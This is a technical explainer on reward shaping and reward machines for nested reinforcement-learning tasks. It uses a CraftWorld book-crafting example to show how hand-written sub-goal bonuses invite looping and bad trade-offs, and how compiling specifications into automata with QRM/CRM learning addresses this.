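# Reward shaping and reward composition for nested task specifications in reinforcement learning

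## Rewards, memory and nested tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour behaviour that earns more reward. Someone has to write the rule that determines the reward. One line is enough for a task like "reach the door". Other tasks are nested, meaning that they contain sub-tasks which have sub-tasks of their own. Some sub-tasks must be done in a fixed order, while others can be done in any order. These tasks also include things the agent must never do.

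Writing rewards for such tasks by hand gets harder as the nesting deepens. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) makes this point about sub-goal rewards in particular. The alternative is to write the task in a formal language and have a program turn it into a reward. Reward composition builds the reward for a whole task out of its parts. Reward shaping adds reward along the way, so the agent gets guidance before it has finished anything. The general idea is decades old. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) attached values to formulas of temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events, and gave an algorithm that turns the result into an ordinary decision problem.

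### Decision processes and event labels

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a rule P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such step. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The agent normally starts without knowing P and has to learn what its actions do by trying them.

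The return is the total reward from some step t onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. An agent that maximises expected return therefore tries to reach the reward sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, γ can be 1.

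A state may be an image of a whole grid or a list of joint angles, which makes it awkward to describe tasks in terms of states. Tasks are instead described with event labels, which are true-or-false facts about the current step, such as "the agent is on the square with the cane". A labelling function L maps each step to the set of labels that are true at it, so a run of the agent produces a sequence of label sets, called its trace. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the labels to preserve enough of the history that the trace alone determines what reward is due and whether the run is over. If the task is to reach one particular state and no label picks out that state, then no reward written over labels can express the task, as *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out.

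### Why the current state is not enough

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) uses CraftWorld, a small grid environment, for crafting tasks in the style of Minecraft. The agent moves forward or turns by 90 degrees, and a label becomes true when the agent steps on the matching square. For example, making paper might require visiting the cane and then the press. The agent sees the whole grid, but the grid doesn't show whether the agent has already visited the cane.

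An agent that visits the cane and then walks to the press makes paper, while one that goes straight to the press does not. The last step of both runs can have the same s, a and s′. A reward function r(s, a, s′) gives that step a single value, so it rewards both runs or neither. If it rewards both, the quickest way to get the reward is to skip the cane. Changing the value can't fix this, because the function's input doesn't include whether the agent visited the cane. The task needs a non-Markovian reward, one that depends on the history of the run.

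The policy has the same problem. On a square halfway between cane and press, the agent should move towards the cane if it has not been there yet and towards the press if it has, but π(a | s) gives the same action probabilities in both cases. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a point q and then a point p. Without some record of whether the robot has reached q, the policy cannot determine which point is the current goal.

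A small memory solves both problems. Let u be 0 at the start, 1 once the agent has visited the cane, and 2 once it has then visited the press. The agent receives a reward of 1 when u changes from 1 to 2, and its policy takes both u and s as input. A reward machine combines this kind of memory with the rewards for its transitions. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use one for an agent that must fetch coffee and then bring it to an office. The rewards for this task are non-Markovian relative to the environment's states S but Markovian relative to pairs from S × U, where U is the set of memory states.

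A designer can also add the missing information to the state by hand. If the grid displayed an inventory that showed the cane, the reward for paper would be Markovian. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on the choice of state as well as the task. Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge this, but they automated the process because it is often difficult to hand-craft a state space with the right amount of history. Another option is to base the reward on a fixed window of recent history. Murphy describes a reward model for Minecraft that checks whether the last K video frames match a goal given in words, such as shearing a sheep for wool. This may well suit a task that takes a few seconds, but it suits the cane task less well because the agent may have visited the cane more than K frames earlier, whatever K the designer chose.

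An environment's transitions, as well as its rewards, can depend on history. *DeepDFA* (2026) distinguishes the two cases and deals mainly with history-dependent rewards. In CraftWorld, too, the transitions are Markovian and only the reward and the end of the episode depend on the past.

### Specifications and the book task

A specification, written φ, is a formal statement of which courses of events count as doing the task. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a set of desirable label sequences. Any given run is either in the set or outside it. The environment and the policy may both involve chance, so a policy as a whole has a satisfaction probability:

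J_φ(π) = the probability that a run ζ generated by π has a trace L(ζ) that satisfies φ.

Five operators are enough for the tasks that follow. Here b is a condition on a single step, and φ₁ and φ₂ are specifications.

| Operator | A finite run satisfies it when |
|---|---|
| eventually b | b holds at some step |
| always b | b holds at every step |
| φ₁ then φ₂ | the run can be cut in two so that the first part satisfies φ₁ and the rest satisfies φ₂ |
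| φ₁ and φ₂ | the run satisfies both |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies at least one |

The table covers finite runs because crafting has an end. Temporal logic usually concerns infinite sequences, but *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, examines what changes when the sequences are finite. For example, "always avoid lava" can be confirmed at the last step of a finite run, but never during an endless one.

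"Then" allows any number of other events between one sub-task and the next. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate "strict-then" for a game of touching coloured balls. Under "strict-then", the agent fails the task if it touches a ball of any other colour during the sequence. The paper's "and" means that the agent completes both sub-tasks in any order, possibly interleaved, as in the table.

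With these operators the book task, adapted from CraftWorld, takes four lines. A bare event such as "cane" is short for "eventually cane".

- paper = cane then press
- leather = hide then tannery
- book = (paper and leather) then table
- the whole task = book and always not lava

A run ends when the agent completes the book, touches lava, or runs out of steps (1,000 in the original experiments).

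The task can be drawn as a tree with an "and" at its root. One branch is the ban on lava. The other is a "then" whose first half is another "and" and whose second half is the single event "table". The inner "and" joins two more "then"s, one for cane followed by press and the other for hide followed by tannery. The longest path from the root to an event passes through and, then, and, then, so the nesting depth is four in operators, or five if every "eventually" is written out. Counted in named tasks, the depth is two, because the book contains paper and leather, which contain no further tasks. The second count matches what Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call height, which is 2 for their book task and 1 for paper and for leather.

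The inner "and" in "paper and leather" has two formal readings. One allows the tasks to be interleaved, so that, ignoring wasted visits, an agent can do cane-then-press and hide-then-tannery in six orders. One of these is cane, hide, press, tannery, which is useful if the cane and the hide are close together. The other reading requires the agent to finish one task before starting the other. The language of Jothimurugan and colleagues has no "and" between tasks, only between conditions on a single state, so a user would have to write "(paper then leather) or (leather then paper)". The interleaved order fails that formula because the run can't be split into two parts that each complete one product. In the machines of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, a sub-task that has started must also finish before the other can begin, so only two of the six orders count.

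### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

Papers on this subject use the word "hierarchical" for things that have little to do with each other.

The hierarchy in a formula consists of nested operators. "Paper and leather" sits inside a "then", which sits inside another "and", and the truth of the whole formula follows from the truth of its parts. The formula specifies which runs count as success, but not how the agent organises its work or its learning.

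A hierarchy of tasks that call other tasks is closer to a computer program with subroutines. The book task calls the paper task, waits for it to finish, and then continues. Other tasks can call the paper task too. In CraftWorld, for example, making a map requires paper and a compass. Such hierarchies get deep quickly. In slides on the same work, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe making a cake, which needs sweetened milk, which needs milk, which needs a bucket, which needs iron. The hierarchy for this task has a height of 4.

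Finally, a hierarchy can rank requirements by importance without nesting them. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) ranks a self-driving car's safety requirements above its target of completing a lap, and that target above comfort.

The lava ban plays a different role in each kind of hierarchy. In the formula, it is one branch of the outermost "and". Among tasks that call each other, it is a condition that can be triggered at any level, so touching lava while making paper also ends the book task. In a ranking, it would come first, followed by the book and then something like a short route. A guarantee proved for one kind of hierarchy need not hold for the others.

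### Maximising reward and satisfying the specification

Once a program has derived a reward from a specification, the agent maximises that reward and makes no other use of the specification. Alur and colleagues call a translation optimality-preserving if, for any transition probabilities P, every policy that is optimal for the derived reward is also optimal for the original specification. The definition covers every P because P is unknown at the time of translation. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the same definition for specifications over infinite runs, and also stresses that the translation may not depend on P.

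The property can fail even for a natural reward. Suppose the agent gets 1 when it completes the book without touching lava and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99, and can take one of two routes. The short route takes 40 steps and runs beside the lava, which the agent slips into in one run out of ten. The detour takes 60 steps and is safe. The satisfaction probabilities are 0.9 for the short route and 1 for the detour, so the detour is better under the specification. But the expected returns are 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.60 for the short route and 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 for the detour, so an agent that maximises return takes the short route.

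For any task with a step limit, this can be repaired by setting γ = 1. The agent then collects the 1 in exactly the runs that satisfy the specification, so the expected return equals the satisfaction probability. But this reward is very hard to learn from, because the agent would have to visit five stations in an acceptable order by chance, without touching lava, before it received any reward other than 0. Designers therefore discount, reward partial progress, give graded scores to near misses, or train the sub-tasks separately. These measures can make learning practical, but they can also change what the agent is maximising. Each measure therefore raises the question of when maximising the derived reward also maximises the satisfaction probability.

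## What goes wrong when sub-goal rewards are written by hand

The obvious way to reward partial progress on the book task is to give a small bonus at each station, say 1 each for the cane, the press, the hide and the tannery, with 10 for the finished book. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that the designer must then decide by hand how to weigh a sub-goal against a broken constraint, how to handle sub-goals that the agent can achieve in several ways, and how to keep it from collecting a bonus again for something it has already done. They built a compiler, SPECTRL, to settle these questions automatically. All three questions arise in the book task, even though it is only two tasks deep.

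Researchers still write sub-goal rewards by hand. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) train agents to obtain an iron pickaxe in Minecraft, and their environment gives a reward of 6 when an agent makes a crafting table along the way. In *Subgoals as Compass*, Choi, Jeong and Han (2026) call reward specification a fundamental challenge that often requires manual engineering.

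### Collecting the same bonus again

In CraftWorld, an agent on the cane square can step off, turn twice and step back on. That takes four actions and makes the label "cane" true again. If the bonus depends only on the label, the agent can earn 1 every four steps, and with γ = 0.99 an endless series of such bonuses is worth

1 + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 25.

The reward for the book is 10, but it comes later and is therefore discounted. An agent that reaches a new station every eight steps and the table at step 40 gets about 3.3 from the bonuses and 6.7 from the book. An agent that reaches the cane at step 8 and never leaves gets about 23. The 1,000-step limit makes almost no difference, since discounting leaves a reward that far away worth next to nothing.

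A larger final reward does not always stop the agent from looping. Each lap around the cane earns 1 but delays all later rewards by four steps, which reduces their value by about 4%. Another lap is therefore worthwhile whenever the rest of the task is worth less than about 25. A final reward of 40 is enough to prevent looping on the small map, but on a map where the table is 100 steps away it is worth only 15, so the agent loops again. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the value of later rewards, so the agent can circle the cane for most of the 1,000 steps and make the book just before time runs out.

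In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal, and the rest carried no penalty.

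Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They gave the agent an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes, averaged across 50 runs, the agent got worse at reaching the goal because it had learned to collect the extra reward by moving in a cycle. For example, repeatedly moving right and then left earns a discounted return of about 50 at their discount factor of 0.99. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar problem in which a robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball may keep touching it without ever trying to score. A 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, the subject of Klassen's slides, traced such faults to the form of the added reward and proposed potential-based shaping, a form that avoids them.

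Most hand-written reward functions use a cruder fix and reward each sub-goal only once. *ERA* (2025) does this for agents that plan and carry out physical tasks. The designer then has to add a flag to the state for every sub-goal.

Rewarding an item only once can also give the agent too little guidance. In the recipes Xu and colleagues give their agents, a stone pickaxe takes three cobblestones and a furnace takes eight, so a bonus for the first cobblestone gives no guidance about the other ten. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) therefore changed a Minecraft reward to give a bonus for each needed item until the agent has enough, so someone has to work out how many it needs.

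Giving each reward only once doesn't always remove the incentive to wander either. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) gave agents early rewards within 200 metres of a destination, once per location and only as they got closer. This was meant to stop them from harvesting rewards around the goal, but a longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one. *HIPIF* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, avoids bonuses for sub-goals and only penalises clear errors, such as repeating the same action with the same result. This leaves agents no bonus to farm, but penalising repetition doesn't guide them towards the next sub-goal.

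### Sub-goals with more than one route

If the designer rewards visits to the cane, press, hide and tannery in that order only, the other five orders that satisfy the specification lose bonuses, even on a map where the cane and the hide are side by side. If the designer rewards the stations in any order, an agent that goes to the press before the cane earns 1 for a useless visit. A visit to the press should earn a reward only if the agent has visited the cane and hasn't yet made paper, and the tannery needs a matching rule. Progress on paper can take three values (nothing, cane, paper) and so can progress on leather, so the designer has nine situations to get right, not counting the table, and a third two-step product would raise that to 27.

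Alternative materials cause a different problem. Suppose the press accepts bark as well as cane. With a separate flag for each, the agent can collect both bonuses although it needs only one material, so the designer has to merge the two flags. Suppose the agent must also make a map, which needs its own sheet of paper. The paper flags must reset after the first sheet is used for the book, or the agent earns no bonus for the second. But resetting a flag makes its bonus available again, so the designer has to check that the agent can't trigger the reset without making progress.

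### Sub-goals against constraints

The lava also needs a penalty, c. Of the two routes from the previous section, the short one takes 40 steps with a one-in-ten chance of lava, and the safe detour takes 60. With a final reward of 10 and no station bonuses, the expected return is about 6.0 for the short route before the penalty and about 5.5 for the detour. If slips happen around step 20, the penalty lowers the short route's expected return by about 0.08c, so the agent chooses the detour only if c is above about 7.

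Another map has no detour, and its only route, again 40 steps long, ends in lava six times out of ten. Under the specification, the agent should still go, because a 0.4 chance of a book is better than none. Its expected return from going is about 2.7 − 0.49c, which is positive only if the penalty c is below about 5.5. With a penalty of 7, the agent stands still until its time is up, and no single penalty gives the right behaviour on both maps.

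Satisfaction probability counts a run that ends in lava and a run that never finishes as equal failures, so a designer who prefers standing still on the second map wants something other than the highest satisfaction probability. People often do want to distinguish these failures, and hand-written rewards can get that comparison wrong as well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could calculate the returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked had the higher expected return. For all nine, this crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, although one of the nine was for a racing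 game.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavier penalty can leave a learner stuck in a policy of not moving. They suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. In practice, all eight groups that described their design process to them had tuned by trial and error. Weights chosen this way suit the conditions in which the designer tested them, but a small change can stop them working, as the two lava maps show.

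### Bonuses that grow with depth

Suppose the designer has solved all of this, so that every bonus pays once and in the right situation. The sizes still have to fit together. If finishing a task pays less than its parts, an agent short of time may do better by picking up loose sub-goals elsewhere than by finishing what it has started. A natural safeguard is to make each task's bonus larger than the sum of its children's bonuses. Let b₀ be the bonus for a single event and let every task have k children. Then

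b₁ > k·b₀, b₂ > k·b₁ > k²·b₀, and in general bₙ > kⁿ·b₀.

With three children per task and four levels of tasks above the events, the top bonus must be more than 3⁴ = 81 times the bonus for an event. This estimate is low because it counts only direct children, and the agent also collects the bonuses further down. If each task's bonus has to outweigh all the bonuses beneath it, the minimum values at the four levels are 3, 18, 108 and 648 times the bonus for an event. Discounting raises these minimums further because the parent's bonus arrives last.

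MineRL, a set of Minecraft environments for reinforcement learning, has rewards that escalate in this way, although along a chain of items instead of a tree. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that the reward doubles with each sub-task and quadruples for the final diamond. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) lists the rewards in full, from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond, with a few neighbouring items sharing a value. The diamond's reward is larger than the total of 547 for all the earlier items, but the iron pickaxe's is slightly smaller than the total of 291 for the items before it.

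Such a spread does little harm while the agent is still learning to chop trees, because it never obtains a diamond. Later, an error of 1% of the diamond's reward is about as large as the rewards for the log, planks, sticks and crafting table combined. If the designer fixes the top reward at 1 instead, the bottom bonuses in the four-level tree must be below 1/81, or about 0.012.

The lava penalty c also depends on the final reward. Both limits on c were calculated for a final reward of 10 and grow in proportion to it. If the book becomes part of a larger task and the top reward rises to 30, the penalty that made the agent take the detour has to rise from about 7 to about 20. Adding a level at the top can therefore require revising the numbers at every level below it.

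### ELLA and the size of the bonus

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) replaces some of this tuning with a formula. Its agents follow written instructions in a grid world, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box". An agent gets a bonus λ for finishing a simpler task, such as going to the red ball, if a trained classifier marks that task as relevant to the instruction. The agent can get the bonus at most once per simpler task in each run. If the run succeeds, ELLA subtracts the bonuses at the last step, adjusted for discounting, so the run has exactly the return it would have had without them. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, if the agent gets a bonus at step 8 and succeeds at step 40, ELLA subtracts 1.38λ at step 40.

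Only failed runs keep their bonuses, and λ must be small enough that no failed run beats a run of the best policy. Let G be the set of low-level tasks and |G| their number. A failed run can collect at most |G| bonuses. If the best policy needs every one of the H steps that a run may last, its return is γ^H·r_H, where r_H is the reward for succeeding at step H. It is therefore enough that

λ < γ^H · r_H / |G|.

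To use this bound, a designer has to know how long a good run may take, the reward for succeeding that late, and how many low-level tasks could earn a bonus. In one test room, H was 128, there were 36 low-level tasks, and the reward for success fell from 20 at the start to 2 at the last step. With γ = 0.99, λ must be below about 0.015, which is tiny compared with the reward for success. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that extra knowledge loosens the bound. If the designer knows that 20 steps are enough and that only five of the low-level tasks are possible in the room, the limit rises to about 2.8.

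For the book task, with four stations, a final reward of 10 and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 0.0001, which is too small to be useful. If the designer knows that the best policy takes at most 60 steps, the bound is about 1.4. On an unfamiliar map, though, the designer usually finds out how fast the best policy is by training one.

In the 2021 experiments, ELLA learned faster than the same algorithm without bonuses in most of the six environments, with three runs per method in each. The bonuses made no difference where the low-level tasks were nearly as hard as the whole instruction, and little difference where there were more than 1.5 million possible instructions. ELLA also needs to recognise when the agent has finished a low-level task. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a classifier for this on 15,000 examples and found that 2,000 were enough, but with 100 its accuracy fell to 66% and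 learning broke down. Choi and colleagues now estimate the agent's current sub-goal from images using only a small set of examples, and withhold the reward when an image looks too unfamiliar.

The proof sketch for the bound compares runs that finish the task with runs that finish only sub-tasks, but it leaves out the chance that an attempt fails. Suppose the agent starts at a fork and can't turn back. One branch is safe and has the four stations but no table. The other has everything, but its entrance runs past lava and the agent gets through one time in ten. If a successful run takes 60 steps, trying for the book returns about 0.55 on average. With λ = 1.3, which the bound of 1.4 allows, visiting the four stations on the safe branch returns about 4.3, so the best policy for the shaped reward never makes a book. To prevent this, the designer would have to multiply the bound by the best policy's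 chance of success, which is the satisfaction probability the agent was supposed to maximise.

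## Compiling a nested specification into a reward machine

A compiler can do the bookkeeping that makes hand-written bonuses error-prone. It translates the specification into a finite automaton, adds rewards to turn the automaton into a reward machine, and combines the machine with the environment. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the result.

### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine by five parts:

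- a finite set U of states, each standing for a stage of progress
- an initial state u₀
- a set F of terminal states, which end the run
- a transition function δ_u(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the current one is u and σ is the set of labels true at this step
- a reward function δ_r(u, σ), which gives the reward for the step

When action a takes the agent from s to s′, the labelling function returns σ = L(s, a, s′). The machine, in state u, outputs the reward δ_r(u, σ) and moves to state δ_u(u, σ). In one version of the coffee task, the office also contains decorations that the agent must not break. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent gets coffee. When the agent reaches the office with the machine in u₁, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and stops. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the run with no reward.

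In the general definition, each machine state outputs a reward function r(s, a, s′) instead of a number. A designer needs this when the reward also depends on something like the force a robot applies to its joints. The basic design has changed little. *RM-VLM* (2026), which starts from natural-language task descriptions, uses a similar definition with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure.

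### From formula to machine

A deterministic finite automaton has states and transitions like those of a reward machine, but no rewards. It reads a sequence of label sets and accepts the sequence if the automaton ends in an accepting state. A set of sequences is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those sequences.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed reward machines as a common format for rewards written in many languages, including several versions of linear temporal logic (LTL), regular expressions, and parts of Golog, a programming language for agents. Formulas in these languages that describe regular sets compile to automata, and software to do this already exists for many of them. A learning algorithm written for reward machines therefore works for all of these languages.

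In LTL, "eventually" can apply to a whole formula as well as to a condition on one step. "Eventually ψ" is true at a step if ψ is true then or later. The book task becomes:

- eventually (cane and eventually (press and eventually table)), and
- eventually (hide and eventually (tannery and eventually table)), and
- always not lava.

The table appears twice, but one visit satisfies both lines if it comes after the paper and the leather. Camacho and colleagues use the same construction for a bridge that needs wood and iron in any order and then a factory. If the book and the map were joined by "and" in this way, however, a single sheet of paper would count for both, which may not be what the designer intended.

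The compiler can build one automaton for each line. The first needs four states: nothing done, cane visited, paper made, and table visited after the paper is made. The second also needs four, and the lava ban needs two. Running all three in parallel gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combined states. In 16 of them the agent has touched lava and can no longer succeed, so they merge into one state, "failed". Another six record a visit to the table that came too early, for example after the paper but before the leather. Each of these merges with the state that lacks the early visit, because the agent must return to the table anyway. That leaves ten states plus "failed".

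Nine of the machine's ten states form a 3 × 3 grid and are labeled (p, l), where p is the progress on paper (0 for nothing, 1 for cane, 2 for paper) and l is the progress on leather. The tenth state is "done". The machine starts in (0, 0).

| Label at this step | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| cane | p goes from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| press | p goes from 1 to 2 | 0 |
| hide | l goes from 0 to 1 | 0 |
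| tannery | l goes from 1 to 2 | 0 |
| table | (2, 2) goes to done | 1 |
| lava | any grid state goes to failed | 0 |

In every other case the state stays the same and the reward is 0. If the agent visits the press first, the machine stays in (0, 0). If the agent then visits cane, hide, press and tannery in that order, the machine goes through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) to (2, 2), and a visit to the table completes the book. The nine pairs from (0, 0) to (2, 2) are the situations that the designer had to get right by hand in the previous section.

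Requiring the agent to finish one product before starting the other, as in the machines of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, removes only the state (1, 1). Their version starts paper only on "cane and not hide", because otherwise two transitions would apply when both labels come true at the same step. In that case, the interleaved machine goes straight to (1, 1) without conflict.

Camacho and colleagues attach rewards to several formulas at once by compiling a list of pairs (r₁ : φ₁), (r₂ : φ₂) and so on into a reward machine. At each step, the machine outputs rᵢ for every φᵢ that the run so far satisfies. They prove that its rewards match the list exactly on every history, and show that it needs no more states than the product of the sizes of the separate automata.

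Once "eventually cane" becomes true it stays true, so the pair (1 : eventually cane) gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the agent could keep collecting it without doing anything more. To prevent this, either the run must end when the formula becomes true, as in the book task, or the formula must hold at only one step. For the coffee task, Camacho and colleagues add a clause that lets the agent reach the office with coffee only at the last step of the run.

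In the worst case, the size of the automaton for an LTL formula over finite runs is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Camacho and colleagues note that translation tools work well in practice. The automaton for the book formula has 11 states, far below the worst case.

### The product process

Joining the machine to the environment gives a decision process whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

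P′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = P(s, a, s′) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′)).

The environment still changes state at random, and the machine's next state is then fully determined. The right-hand side uses nothing from before the current step, so both the transitions and the reward are Markovian. For example, stepping onto the table square gives a reward of 1 when the machine is in state (2, 2) and 0 when it is in any of the other eight grid states. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the product has the same expected return in the original task, so any standard algorithm can be used. On a 7 × 7 map where the agent can face four directions, there are 196 combinations of position and direction, and the product has 196 × 9 = 1,764 states in which the task is still running.

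The machine state can also supply information missing from the agent's observation. In the environments of *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), adding the exact machine state to the observation is enough to make the process Markovian.

A long window of recent history is a poor substitute for a reward machine, at least in the small tests of *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. The tasks involved visiting places in an office in a set order. One agent's neural network received the last 100 states as input, which should have been enough to cover every step, but the agent still did worse than those that used a machine. Lengthening the window makes the network harder to train.

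### How interleaving multiplies states

Putting sub-tasks in sequence adds states, while letting the agent interleave them multiplies states. Suppose there are k sub-tasks of m steps each. In a fixed order they need km + 1 states. If the agent may interleave them, its progress on each sub-task takes one of m + 1 values, whatever its progress on the others. The joint machine therefore needs

(m + 1) × (m + 1) × … × (m + 1) = (m + 1)ᵏ

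states, compared with k(m + 1) for k separate machines. With two-step sub-tasks like paper and leather, and leaving out any final step and the failed state, the numbers are:

| Sub-tasks (k) | Separate states, 3k | Joint states, 3ᵏ | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 90 |
| 5 | 15 | 243 | 113,400 |
| 10 | 30 | 59,049 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column is (km)!/(m!)ᵏ. The machine is far smaller than a list of orders because runs that have made the same progress share a state. In the game of coloured balls, one task has three two-colour sequences, which give 27 joint states, and another has two three-colour sequences, which give 16.

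Forbidding interleaving reduces the number of states less than one might expect, because the machine still has to record which sub-tasks are finished. For ten two-step sub-tasks, it needs 2¹⁰ states with nothing in progress and 10 × 2⁹ with one sub-task half done, or 6,144 in all.

Ten small counters can store the agent's progress, but a tabular learner needs separate values for every combination of position and progress. With ten sub-tasks, the small map has about 11.6 million combinations. Separate tables for paper and leather would be much smaller. The agent could use them to learn how to make each product, but not which station to visit next when both are unfinished, because that depends on its progress on both. Machines that call other machines are one way to avoid building the joint machine.

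### Using each step for every machine state

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates a value for each action in each state. On the product process, q(s, u, a) estimates the return from taking action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects its estimate:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. If the step ends the run, the term with γ is zero.

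Applying this directly wastes a lot of experience. An agent that wanders onto the table in machine state (0, 0) learns only that the table is useless at the start. But the machine's code is known, so the agent can also work out what would have happened in every other machine state, such as (2, 2), where the same step would have earned a reward of 1.

Toro Icarte and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), from their 2018 paper, keeps a separate value function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), from their later paper, published in a journal in 2022, uses a single value function with the machine state as an input. For every state ū in U, CRM adds the experience

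⟨s, ū, a, δ_r(ū, σ), s′, δ_u(ū, σ)⟩, with σ = L(s, a, s′).

In the book task, each step yields nine experiences instead of one. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the agent steps onto the table, whatever stage the task is at, the estimated value of that step in (2, 2) rises to 0.5, and the second time it rises to 0.75. Later visits to neighbouring squares pass this value back across the map. When the agent then steps onto the tannery, the estimate for (2, 1) rises too, because the tannery would have moved the machine from there to (2, 2). The agent can in principle learn how to make a book before it has made one. It has to try every action in every position, but not at every stage of the task.

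The extra experiences are valid because P(s, a, s′) is the same in all nine machine states, so each experience has the right probability in the product process. Toro Icarte and colleagues can therefore reuse the standard proof that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often and the values are stored in a table. This guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks. With tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates.

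In this proof, the optimal policy is the one that maximizes the machine's discounted reward, so with γ = 0.99 both algorithms would still converge to the short route beside the lava in the first section's example.

In the 2018 experiments, QRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four office tasks. Ordinary Q-learning on the product had not found an optimal policy by the end of training, and hierarchical methods, which learn a separate policy for each event, converged to suboptimal policies. QRM also performed best on ten crafting tasks and, with neural networks, in the game of coloured balls. The 2022 experiments repeated these comparisons with CRM and added HalfCheetah, a simulated robot with six joints. CRM learned the best final policies in all but one experiment. Its lead over Q-learning was smaller when the agent trained on one office task instead of four, because it had fewer machine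 states to share experience between.

The two robot tasks show when this sharing helps. In one, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM averaged 9 laps and a hierarchical method about 6. The same learning algorithm without CRM was no better than random after 30 million steps. The extra experiences helped because a robot on its way to one point often passes through situations that are useful for reaching the other. In the other task, the robot had to run through a series of points, with a reward only at the last. A robot that has never got that far earns nothing in any machine state, so changing the machine state adds little. CRM reached the end in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, while the hierarchical method, which also received a reward at each intermediate point, took fewer than 90.

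CRM also needs more computation because it makes one update per machine state at every step, or about 59,000 updates per step for ten interleaved sub-tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested updating a random subset when there are too many. The machine can also supply potentials for reward shaping, which adds guidance to the reward itself.

### Counting, quantifiers and arithmetic

A reward machine can count up to any fixed number, such as the three cobblestones for a pickaxe, by using a state for each count. Because it has only finitely many states, it can't check that the agent has returned as many tools as it borrowed if that number has no limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the machine, a memory that can grow during the run. The extended machine can handle deterministic context-free languages, which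 include all regular languages as well as some that require this kind of matching.

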